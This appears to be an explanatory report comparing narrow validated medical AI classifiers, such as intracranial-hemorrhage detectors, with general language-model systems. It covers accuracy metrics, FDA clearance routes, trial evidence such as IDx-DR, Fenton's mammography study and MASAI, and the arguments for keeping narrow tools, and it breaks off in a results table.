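# Replacing Narrow Validated Classifiers with General Language-Model Systems in High-Stakes Tasks

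## Narrow classifiers, general models and the ways one replaces the other

A narrow classifier is an AI model trained to do one defined task and return a score or one of a few fixed answers. Hospitals use such models on scans, pathology laboratories on tissue slides and banks on card payments, normally after someone has measured their error rates on that task. A general model, also called a foundation model, learns from broad data and can do many tasks. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are general models. General models are now taking on narrow classifiers' work in several different ways, which people often lump together as "replacement".

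The task is to flag bleeding inside the skull (intracranial hemorrhage) on a head CT scan. Such a bleed can kill quickly, but in a busy emergency department the scan may wait in a queue before a radiologist opens it. Software that detects a likely bleed can move the scan up the queue.

### Three answers to the same scan

Scaida BrainCT-ICH is a narrow classifier for this job. According to the clearance summary from the FDA (2025), the US agency that regulates medical devices, the software takes in a head CT and returns only whether hemorrhage is suspected. It does not identify which of five kinds of bleed is present, and it does not remove scans from the queue. The summary also states the software's intended use, which is the legal statement of what a device is for, who may use it and on which patients. BrainCT-ICH is intended for trained radiologists, who still read every image in full,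 to use on CT scans taken without contrast dye in patients aged 22 and above.

A general model can act as a classifier when a user gives it a question and a fixed set of answers. For example, the user supplies a scan, asks "Is there an intracranial hemorrhage?" and lists "yes" and "no" as the options. The model returns a probability for each option, such as 0.91 for "yes" and 0.09 for "no". The user can then ask about a skull fracture without anyone having to build new software.

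A generative system writes text, so it can report details, and make errors, that a yes-or-no device cannot. Neuro-VL, which Zhao, Rao and colleagues built at the University of Michigan and described in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026), reads head CT and brain MRI, drafts reports and answers follow-up questions. On one head CT, it identified blood around the brain from a ruptured aneurysm and the later surgery to clip it. But evaluators of an early version also found it describing findings on a type of MRI image that it had not been given.

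A system's output space is the set of all answers it can give. Scaida can give two answers, the question-driven model can give any answer the user listed, and Neuro-VL can give more answers than anyone could list.

### How a narrow classifier learns, and when it raises a flag

To train the network, radiologists label thousands of past scans as showing a bleed or not. The network scores each scan, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that scans with bleeds score higher and the others lower. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens Healthineers detector trained on about 28,000 CT series from six sites in the United States, Canada and India, 35% of them from patients with a bleed. The software first finds landmarks in the skull and straightens the head in the image. It then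 removes bone and other features that could cause errors, and looks for blood in slices taken in two directions. If it finds none, it stops and returns a negative.

The network outputs a score, and the developer must choose the threshold above which the software raises an alert. This threshold is called the operating point. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but produces more false alarms.

Retraining can also shift the balance between missed bleeds and false alerts. Tombach and colleagues ran an older and a newer version of the detector on the same 996 scans, 103 of which showed a bleed. The newer version caught 91 bleeds, up from 80, but its false alerts doubled from 22 to 44. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the harm of a missed bleed compares with the radiologist time wasted on false alerts, which accuracy figures don't measure.

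### What the metrics measure

A classifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity might process 1,000 head scans, 2% of which show a bleed. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No bleed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

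So the radiologist gets 68 alerts, of which 19 are real and 49 are false. The share of alerts that are real is the positive predictive value, here 28%. People who hear "95% accurate" rarely expect a figure that low. It follows from the rarity of bleeds:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of scans that show a bleed. If it rises to 10%, the same classifier gives 95 true alerts and 45 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 68%.

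Test sets often contain a far higher share of bleeds than hospitals see. The FDA summary reports a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 88.7% for Scaida on 294 scans, 63.9% of which showed a bleed. On that mix, roughly 93% of alerts would be right. At a prevalence of 2%, the same rates would give about 17 true alerts and 111 false ones per 1,000 scans.

Figures from ordinary practice fall between those extremes. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three bleed detectors at their vendors' default thresholds on 3,902 emergency scans from one Stockholm hospital, where 4.5% of patients had a bleed. The best, made by Aidoc, caught 159 of 176 bleeds with 39 false alerts, a positive predictive value of 80%. The weakest caught 108 with 105 false alerts, a positive predictive value of 51%. The true sensitivities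 may be a little lower, because nobody re-read the scans that both radiologists and all three products had passed as clean. The 2025 meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* puts the positive predictive value for unselected emergency patients at about 50 to 61%. It treats the false alerts as manageable because an alert only brings a radiologist to the scan sooner and does not start treatment.

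These numbers apply to only one threshold. To describe a classifier across every threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the share of non-cases flagged and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one. Scaida's AUROC was 0.926, on a scale where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking.

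A model can have a high AUROC and still make bad decisions. Erickson and Salehi (2026), in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, asked the general model Qwen3.8-27B to identify which of four MRI sequences (types of MRI image) each of 400 brain scans was. Its AUROC was a near-perfect 0.989, but only 61.5% of its answers were right, and it never chose FLAIR, one of the four sequences. AUROC was high because it measures ranking across scans, and the model gave FLAIR a higher probability on FLAIR scans than on others. But it always gave another sequence a higher probability than FLAIR, so it got every FLAIR scan wrong.

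A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. If such a model gives 100 scans a bleed probability of 0.8, about 80 of them have a bleed. Researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps into an expected calibration error, where 0 is ideal. Calibration matters most where a hospital wants to act on confident answers and pass doubtful ones to a person. It often doesn't carry over to new settings. A network trained on scans of which 35% show a bleed will tend to give probabilities that are too high in a department where only 2% do, until someone recalibrates it.

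### Pretraining, backbones and zero-shot use

Labelling is the expensive part of building a narrow classifier, and each new finding needs new labels. Annalise Enterprise, another narrow head-CT device, flags acute infarct, the tissue death that follows a blocked artery. Its network was trained on more than 200,000 brain CT studies labelled by radiologists, according to the FDA summary (2026).

Pretraining avoids some of that cost by first training a network on a very large collection of data without task labels. In *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) at New York University pretrained a network on 361,663 head CT scans. One of their two methods hides parts of a scan and trains the network to fill them in. The other trains the network to produce matching outputs for different views of the same scan. Neither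 method needs a radiologist to label the scans. Pretraining produces a backbone, the part of a model that turns an input into an internal representation that one or many functions can use.

Fine-tuning then adapts the backbone to a task by continuing to train it on a smaller labelled set. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their backbone separately for each of ten detection tasks, including several kinds of bleed. The average AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.734 for networks of the same type trained from scratch. On some tasks, the backbone performed about as well with 512 labelled scans as with the full training set. Each fine-tuned model is still a narrow classifier that does one task and returns one score, but it builds on what the backbone learned about head scans before fine-tuning.

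Zero-shot use requires no labelled examples for the task. It generally needs a model that has learned from images and text together, so that a written question can define the task. For instance, Zhao and colleagues trained the image-reading part of Neuro-VL to match scans with sentences from their radiology reports. The network can then compare a new scan with a written description of a finding, even if it was never trained to detect that finding.

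Zero-shot results vary widely. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, ran four general models on 86 public medical tasks. The best reached an AUROC of 0.90 for hemorrhage on head CT but 0.54, barely better than guessing, for clots in the lung arteries. Scaida's 0.926 comes from different scans, so comparing it with the 0.90 doesn't show which system is better.

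The models called general here vary in breadth. The New York backbone was trained only on images of the head and Neuro-VL only on images of the head and neck, while Qwen3.8-27B can take a radiograph, a device record or non-medical text such as a poem.

### Forms of replacement

The least visible form of replacement puts a general model inside a device with fixed outputs. A January letter from the FDA (2026) clears Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body for sale under the same triage software regulation that covers Scaida. In *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT*, Aidoc says the product is built on its CARE foundation model and covers 14 acute conditions, 11 of them newly cleared. The manufacturer has changed the model behind the flags and can add conditions without starting each from scratch, but the radiologist still receives flags, and a tester can still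 score each one as right or wrong.

FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that developers generally do not intend foundation models to be medical devices, but that a product built on one for a medical purpose can be a device. The document warns that a manufacturer who builds on another company's model may know little about its training data and may not control when the model changes.

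In the next form, a general model replaces the classifier directly and is restricted to a list of answers. Decision models, also called System 1 models, are built for this and return a probability for each listed answer in one pass, without writing text. An ordinary language model can imitate one. Erickson and Salehi lettered the options, told the model to reply with a single letter, and read off the probability it had given to each letter. They discarded the probabilities of all other outputs and rescaled the rest to sum to one. This form is attractive because the user can change the task by rewriting the question. However, a new question has no measured sensitivity or specificity, and someone still has to find a threshold for it on local scans.

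Generative systems such as Neuro-VL and Harrison.Rad 1.5 go furthest. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, for research purposes only, that drafts reports from plain X-rays, earlier studies and clinical notes. Such a system may write different text about the same scan on two runs, and a tester cannot score a paragraph simply by counting right and wrong flags. To handle this, Zhao and colleagues asked Neuro-VL 31,975 questions with fixed answers and had a second language model compare its draft reports with the radiologist's own. The fixed-answer questions yield firm numbers, but those numbers measure how well the system does the classifier's job, and they do not necessarily apply to the free text a doctor would read.

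Evidence for one form of replacement is weak evidence for another. The clearance of Aidoc's device shows that a general backbone can pass review when its outputs are fixed, but it has little bearing on whether a report-writing system could pass.

Replacement can also happen informally, when staff consult a chatbot that no regulator has cleared for the purpose. Shankar, Sakalecha and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Role of ChatGPT in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, tested something similar at a teaching hospital in India. They uploaded head-CT images from 276 patients to the ordinary ChatGPT website and measured 89.9% sensitivity and 84.8% specificity. The test conditions favored the chatbot, because half the patients had a bleed and the researchers picked four to six slices per patient, making sure to include any bleed. A doctor with an unread scan does not know which slices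 to pick. Even at the measured rates, 1,000 scans with 20 bleeds would produce about 149 false alarms.

### The positions in dispute

Some argue for keeping the narrow classifier because its task is defined and its error rates are known. Others would replace it with a general system that covers many more findings, uses the patient's history and can explain its output in words. A compromise restricts a general model to a fixed list of answers, so that it can cover more cases while a hospital or bank can still test its outputs.

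The disagreement is about what limited outputs guarantee, which kind of system is more accurate in radiology, pathology and fraud detection, whether anyone can predict where each kind will fail, and whether an open-ended system can be validated.

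## How the FDA clears narrow medical AI, and what it has cleared since 1995

The FDA must authorize a narrow classifier such as BrainCT-ICH before a company can sell it to American hospitals. The agency reviews diagnostic software as a medical device, under the same law that covers scanners, hip implants and toothbrushes, and has no separate standard for AI. How much evidence it requires depends on how much harm the device could do and what the manufacturer says the device is for.

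### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA puts every device in one of three classes according to risk. Class I is the lowest and includes manual toothbrushes. Class III is the highest and covers life-sustaining devices, many implants and anything else that could pose an unreasonable risk of injury. Most narrow classifiers are in class II.

Manufacturers of devices in every class must follow general controls, such as registering with the FDA, meeting manufacturing standards and reporting injuries. Class II devices can also have special controls, which FDA's *Regulatory Controls* describes as usually specific to one type of device. These controls may require particular test data, warnings on the label or monitoring after sale. A class III device needs premarket approval, the strictest route. To get it, the manufacturer must give the FDA valid scientific evidence that the device is safe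 and effective for its intended use.

Most class II devices take a lighter route called the 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer picks a similar device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The comparison covers intended use, technology and, where needed, performance tests, according to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*. The technology can differ if the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a life-sciences consultancy. For a new bleed detector, this usually means showing on a test set that it is about as accurate as a detector the FDA has already cleared. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that patients do better. The FDA aims to decide within 90 review days, though the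 median AI clearance in 2025 took 142 days from submission.

A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in class III, even if its risk is low. The De Novo route lets a manufacturer ask the FDA to move it into class I or II. If the FDA agrees, it creates a regulation for the new type, usually with special controls, and later manufacturers can use the device as their predicate.

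On every route, the intended use a company claims affects both the evidence it needs and what the clearance covers. A company that says its software only moves scans up a radiologist's queue often needs only a test on stored scans. If it claimed that the same software could rule out a bleed without a radiologist, it would need much stronger evidence. Children are outside BrainCT-ICH's intended use, so a hospital that ran it on them would be relying on error rates that nobody submitted to the FDA.

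### PAPNET and ImageChecker

The earliest decision on the FDA's list of AI devices dates from September 29, 1995 (Lee and Youn, 2026, *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*). The list has two devices from that year. One is PAPNET, usually called the first medical AI, which received premarket approval for rechecking Pap smears, the cell samples examined for signs of cervical cancer. A neural network picked out the most suspicious-looking cells on a slide that a person had already read as negative, and a technician then looked at images of those cells. In Britain's PRISMATIC trial (1999), PAPNET was used in the first reading of smears. It was about as sensitive as conventional screening and took less time.

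In 1998 the FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker, the first radiology device on the list. A radiologist read a mammogram, then turned on the software's marks and looked again at any spots it had highlighted. This kind of software was then in class III, so it too needed premarket approval. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA has since moved it to class II with special controls.

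ImageChecker looked promising on old films. *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (Warren Burhenne et al., 2000) examined 427 earlier mammograms of women later found to have breast cancer. Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcomes judged that 115 of the mammograms had warranted a recall for more tests. The software marked the cancer in 89 of those 115. In the same study, the recall rates of 14 radiologists did not rise significantly after the software was installed. If radiologists acted on the correct marks and ignored the rest, the software would help them catch many missed cancers with few extra recalls.

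Few devices followed for a long time. The FDA authorized only 42 AI devices from 1995 to 2015, about two a year.

### What a submission contains

In 2018 the FDA granted De Novo requests for three devices whose decision summaries show what a submission involves. ContaCT, from Viz.ai, looks for a blocked large artery on stroke patients' CT angiograms, which are scans taken with dye in the blood vessels. OsteoDetect, from Imagen Technologies, marks suspected breaks at the wrist end of the radius, a forearm bone. IDx-DR, from IDx, screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The software consultancy Innolitics reproduces the summaries in its records *ContaCT*, *OsteoDetect* and *IDx-DR*.

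| Device | Role | Main accuracy test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT | Alerts a stroke specialist while radiologists read every scan as usual | 300 stored scans from two sites | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| OsteoDetect | Marks X-rays for a clinician who is reading them | 1,000 stored images from one site | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| IDx-DR | Gives a screening result with no specialist reading the images | 900 patients enrolled at ten primary care sites | 87.4% | 89.5% |

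A submission covers a particular version of the software. Before the main test, the developer locks the model by fixing its weights and operating point. ContaCT, for example, measures how far dye extends along the large arteries and sends an alert if the length is below a fixed 60 mm. Imagen set OsteoDetect's operating point to give 95% sensitivity on training data it had held back, but sensitivity on 1,000 new images was 92.1%. Such drops are common on new data, which is why a developer's own tuning figures are not enough.

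The manufacturer also chooses its endpoints, the measures that decide whether the test succeeds, before it sees any results. Otherwise it could report whichever numbers came out well. IDx set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Viz.ai also had goals for ContaCT, but the FDA blacked them out in the public summary, so outsiders can see how ContaCT scored but not what score it needed.

In a standalone test, the software works alone on cases that the developer did not use in training, and testers compare its answers with a reference standard. For ContaCT, neuroradiologists reviewed all 300 scans, and another neuroradiologist settled any disagreements. About half the scans showed a blockage, a far higher share than a hospital would see. Viz.ai could exclude scans with metal artifacts, missing slices or badly timed dye. The software is meant to reject such scans in use too, so the measured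 rates apply to the scans it accepts.

The FDA asks for results on important subgroups because an average can hide poor performance in some of them. OsteoDetect's specificity was 93% to 95%, depending on the view, for wrists that had not had surgery, but only 75% to 78% for wrists that had. A third of the test images were taken after surgery, so a clinic that mostly sees fresh injuries might have a lower rate of false alarms than the overall average, and an orthopedic follow-up clinic might have a higher one.

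The special controls for OsteoDetect's device type require evidence that clinicians perform better with the software than without it, because the software's own accuracy doesn't show how well they will do when using it. Imagen ran a study in which 24 clinicians, from radiologists to family doctors, each read 200 cases twice, once with the software's marks and once without. The two readings were at least a month apart so that the clinicians would forget the cases. With the marks, their AUROC rose from 0.840 to 0.889, missed fractures fell from 540 to 421 out of 2,136 readings of cases with a fracture, and false alarms fell from 296 to 228. But the clinicians knew they were in a study, and 44.5% of the cases had a fracture, so they may have paid more attention to the marks than a doctor on a busy shift would.

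Viz.ai did no reader study for ContaCT, because the software's only diagnostic output is the alert. The special controls for triage software instead require evidence that the software speeds up attention to urgent cases. For 44 of the patients whose blockage ContaCT found, hospital records showed when the usual phone call to a specialist was made. The call came an average of 59 minutes after the scan, compared with 7 minutes for ContaCT's alert. The phone call was faster in two of these cases. The FDA acknowledged that the small subset might bias the result but thought the gap was too large for bias to explain.

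The FDA considered ContaCT low risk because radiologists still read every scan. If the software misses a blockage, the patient gets the usual care, and a false alert wastes a little of a specialist's time. That reasoning fails if staff relax when no alert comes, or treat an alert as a diagnosis. The decision summary lists using alerts for diagnosis among the risks, and the agency later sent clinicians a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, about this type of software.

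The last main part of a submission is the labelling, which includes the instructions and warnings for users. It must state which patients and equipment the device is meant for, the conditions in which it may fail, and the test results. OsteoDetect's labelling limits it to adults and to three models of X-ray machine, and warns that the software does not check for other fractures.

### The retinopathy trial

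IDx-DR needed stronger evidence because no doctor checks its reading. A staff member at a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye. The software then reports whether it detected more than mild retinopathy, or that the images are not good enough. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, while those with a negative result may not have another eye examination for a year.

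*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx's system on new patients under realistic conditions. Abràmoff founded IDx, so the trial was not independent of the company. It enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received one four-hour training session. For the reference standard, professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic images with a different camera, and three expert readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results.

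Of the 819 patients the team could analyze, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them. It gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621. These counts give the 87.4% sensitivity and 89.5% specificity in the FDA summary. The trial had recruited extra patients with poor blood-sugar control, who are more likely to have eye disease. After correcting for that, Abràmoff and colleagues reported 87.2% and 90.7%. Both figures beat the trial's goals, but the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be a few points below the 85% goal.

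About 73% of positive results and about 96% of negative results were correct. The extra high-risk patients raised the share of positive results that were correct. Of the 500 patients recruited in the ordinary way, 97 had the disease, and at that rate roughly two-thirds of positive results would be correct. The FDA saw little risk in a false positive because it leads only to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

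The software did better on severe disease, where a miss would do the most harm, and flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. In a separate test of consistency, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras, and the software gave the same result every time for 23 of them.

A laboratory test of a nearly identical version had found 97% sensitivity, about ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the trial's harder reference standard and partly to its use of photographs taken by novices. The trial was also harder because it recruited patients as they came instead of using a prepared set of images. Most devices on the FDA's list have not been through a comparable trial, and their accuracy on stored images may likewise overstate their accuracy in a clinic.

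The trial also gives some idea of what a narrow device misses. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. Those results did not count as errors, because the software tests only for retinopathy. Its labelling includes a warning that it does not screen for glaucoma or any other disease, but a patient told that the eye test was negative may not realize this.

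In April 2018, the FDA granted the De Novo request for IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorized in any field of medicine. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

### Changing a model after clearance

Retraining can change a model's errors, as it did with the Siemens bleed detector. A manufacturer normally has to file a new 510(k) before making a significant change to a cleared device. IDx's submission included a protocol that defined how large a change would require one.

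If the FDA authorizes a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it specifies without another submission. The plan is part of the original submission and describes each change, how the manufacturer will carry it out and test it, and how it will assess the effects. For example, the maker of a bleed detector might ask to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, on condition that sensitivity and specificity on a fixed test set do not fall. The newer Siemens version would have failed this condition because of its extra false alerts, even though some hospitals might prefer it.

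The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. They are still uncommon, and only 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 (10.2%) had one, according to a count cited by IntuitionLabs. The agency and its Canadian and British counterparts want the plans to be focused and bounded, so a plan to improve the model in general would not qualify. A plan also depends on repeating the same test on each new version, which is easy to arrange for a device with one task and two possible answers.

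### What the FDA has authorized

The FDA's September 2026 update lists 1,614 AI devices, covering decisions through June 29. The number of devices authorized each year rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, with 181 in the first half of 2026.

Radiology accounts for about 76% of the devices (1,230) and cardiovascular medicine for about 10% (154), according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Lee and Youn suggest that radiology leads because hospitals digitized their images early, large labelled collections exist, the tasks are easy to define, and scanner manufacturers can add AI to machines they already sell. Radiology's share of authorizations has started to fall, from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025, but other fields remain far behind. Pathology, where the FDA has authorized prostate-biopsy tools from Paige and ArteraAI, had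 only nine devices by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

Lee and Youn found that 1,376 of the 1,430 devices authorized by the end of 2025, or 96.2%, had come through the 510(k) route. PAPNET and ImageChecker had to pass the strictest review, but nearly all their successors needed only to match a device already on sale. This is partly because of the De Novo decisions of 2018. The decision on ContaCT created the regulation for triage software, under which the FDA has since cleared BrainCT-ICH and Aidoc's multi-condition device, which runs on a general model.

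Each entry in these totals is an authorization, so a new version of an old product can be counted again. The FDA finds devices mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries, and *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page that hosts the list, warns that the list is not comprehensive. Not all 1,614 entries are diagnostic classifiers, because the list also includes software that improves or processes images without looking for disease. An authorization also doesn't mean that any hospital uses the product.

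The FDA's list does not yet mark which devices contain general models. A review of 1,016 authorizations up to December 2024, cited by IntuitionLabs, found no sign of a large language model in any of them. The FDA says it will look for ways to tag such devices, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on regulating devices that use generative AI. Its three decades of experience are therefore almost entirely with systems whose outputs it could list in advance.

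### What clearance proves

Authorization means that a device was acceptably accurate for its claimed use in the tests its manufacturer submitted. Such a device may still do little for patients, as the old mammography aids show. Those aids were already in wide use by the time researchers measured their effect in ordinary screening.

In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three US states from 1998 to 2002. Seven facilities began using detection software during that time, so the researchers could compare their results before and after, and with those of facilities that never used it. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate rose by nearly 20%. Sensitivity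 went from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 screenings hardly changed.

One objection was that these were early products, that radiologists were still learning to use them, and that the mammograms were on film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined a later period, 2003 to 2009, when digital mammograms were in use. It compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost the same, and radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings in both groups. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it.

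Neither study assigned the software at random, so differences between patients or facilities may have affected the results. But both studies included enough mammograms that a large benefit should have been visible, and neither found one. Tests on old films had shown that the software could mark cancers radiologists had missed. But it also marked many normal mammograms, and radiologists had to decide which marks to believe. Some may have dismissed correct marks or looked less carefully at areas without marks. Current mammography AI is more accurate, so these results don't carry over to it directly. But testing the software alone still wouldn't reveal problems in how radiologists use it.

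Nobody has done comparable research on most newer devices. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device on the market by early December 2025. The search found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices, and studies of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions for only three. It would have missed trials that were unregistered or did not name the device. An outcome trial might not be worth running for software that only cleans up an image, but three is very few for a list that includes hundreds of devices meant to detect disease. The IDx-DR trial was good, but it measured agreement with expert graders and did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight.

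IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 authorized devices in which 5.8%, or about 40, were later recalled, mostly for software defects. A recall can be a software fix, so it doesn't necessarily mean hospitals stopped using the product. The figure probably understates how many devices have faults, because many were new and problems take time to appear.

Such findings usually draw the reply that clearance was never meant to show patient benefit. This is true of the 510(k), where the legal test is whether a device is equivalent to its predicate. There is also a practical case against requiring an outcome trial for every triage tool, since each trial would take years and the manufacturer might replace the model before the results came in. Where doctors already have an effective treatment, it can be reasonable to infer a tool's benefit without a trial. ContaCT's decision summary cites research that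 patients gain an average of 4.2 days of healthy life for each minute sooner that a clot is removed from a brain artery, so an alert that involves a specialist 50 minutes earlier could bring a large benefit.

The inference holds only if patients get treated sooner, which requires the specialist to respond to the alert and the hospital to have a team and an operating room ready. The FDA left those steps to the local health system. It had also seemed reasonable to assume that mammography software able to spot missed cancers would help radiologists find more of them. ImageChecker had even gone through premarket approval, which requires evidence of effectiveness. Requiring premarket approval for more AI devices would not show whether they improve care unless the FDA also asked for trials in ordinary practice.

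## The case for keeping narrow classifiers

The case for keeping narrow classifiers rests on what a hospital can find out about a tool before relying on it. Its supporters can accept that general models are capable. In *Position*, a workshop paper on language models in biomedicine, Wasi (2026) calls the pursuit of large generalist models "fundamentally misaligned with the high-risk nature of biomedical applications" and argues for specialized ones.

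Professional bodies don't go that far, but they ask for conditions that narrow tools can meet more easily. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) says the evidence for a tool should match the complexity of its task and its possible effect on patients. By that standard, a bleed detector needs much less evidence than a system that reports on everything in a scan.

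### The argument from a specified task

The argument has five steps, and each depends on the one before.

1. The manufacturer specifies a task, such as detecting hemorrhage on adult head CT scans taken without dye. European device law, like American law, starts here. According to *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, a provider must define the intended use and then estimate, reduce and monitor the risks that follow from it.

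2. The task determines which cases belong in a test, so a tester can draw a representative sample. For the bleed detector, this could be every adult head CT from several emergency departments over three months. Specialists can usually agree on the right answer for each scan. The editorial *Legal Frameworks for Governing Generalist and Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* says imaging adopted AI early because so many of its tasks were "bounded and verifiable" in this way.

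3. The tester fixes the model and its operating point, runs the sample and counts the errors. A hospital can combine the resulting rates with its own prevalence to predict how many false alerts it will get each week. It can also repeat the test on its own scans.

4. Staff learn when to trust the tool, because it answers the same question every day. For example, a clinician can learn that OsteoDetect's marks are less reliable on wrists that have had surgery.

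5. Someone is accountable for a stated claim. If a detector misses far more bleeds than its FDA summary reports, the hospital knows which claim was wrong and which company made it.

The last two steps are weaker than the others. Radiologists had years to learn which of the older mammography aids' marks to trust, yet the aids brought no measurable benefit. As for accountability, a manufacturer answers to the regulator for its claims, but it is less clear who must compensate an injured patient. The Royal College of Radiologists reports little case law on healthcare AI that fails to perform as expected, and it wants a national deliberation on liability.

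### Where each form of replacement breaks the argument

A device with fixed outputs can use a general backbone and still leave all five steps intact. Aidoc's abdominal CT product, for example, covers 14 conditions, and each is still a specified task. But good results on one condition are weak evidence of good results on another. Radiologists made a similar point about narrow tools when a manufacturer asked the FDA to let companies with one cleared detection product sell others without a 510(k). The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) reports their view that clearance of one device doesn't show that a company's quality control is sound for other body areas, scan types or findings. They also feared that less FDA review would shift the work of checking to hospitals, which aren't paid for it.

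Updates are another risk for these devices, especially if the general model belongs to another company. Members of the British college already worry about unannounced updates to the tools they use.

The argument for relying on a decision model's answer usually fails because nobody has measured the model's error rate on a question that a doctor has just typed. The developer never claimed that the model could answer that question, so the doctor or hospital is now making that claim. If the hospital itself tests the model on the question, it takes on work that a manufacturer does for a narrow device.

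Generative systems cause problems earlier, when the test sample is chosen. In its August 2026 discussion paper, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledged that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Later, staff have more trouble learning how a system typically behaves if it words its findings differently each time. When a chain of models, prompts and retrieved documents produces an error, it may be hard to determine who is responsible.

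The proposed remedies for general models mostly return to evaluating them on specific tasks. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Testimony to FDA DHAC on GenAI Oversight* (2025) asks manufacturers to separate what a foundation model can do from what the device is for. It would keep measuring sensitivity and specificity for each clinical task, and would also measure how often the system invents findings and how consistent it is across similar cases. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* also concludes that providers must arrive at a set of task-specific options and show that the system is safe for an actual task. A defender of narrow classifiers can fairly reply that limiting a general model to specific tasks gives up much of the generality that made it attractive.

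When staff ask an ordinary chatbot about a scan, no manufacturer has specified that task, so there is no performance claim to test. The person who typed the question has to judge the answer alone.

### The MASAI trial

The best outcome evidence for a narrow tool comes from MASAI, a breast cancer screening trial in Sweden. It was the first randomized trial to use AI software in a mammography screening program, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software, Transpara, is a neural network that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk.

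Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, one radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. These radiologists could also see the software's findings as they read.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew quickly afterward. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The figures for cancers found at screening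 come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarizes.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
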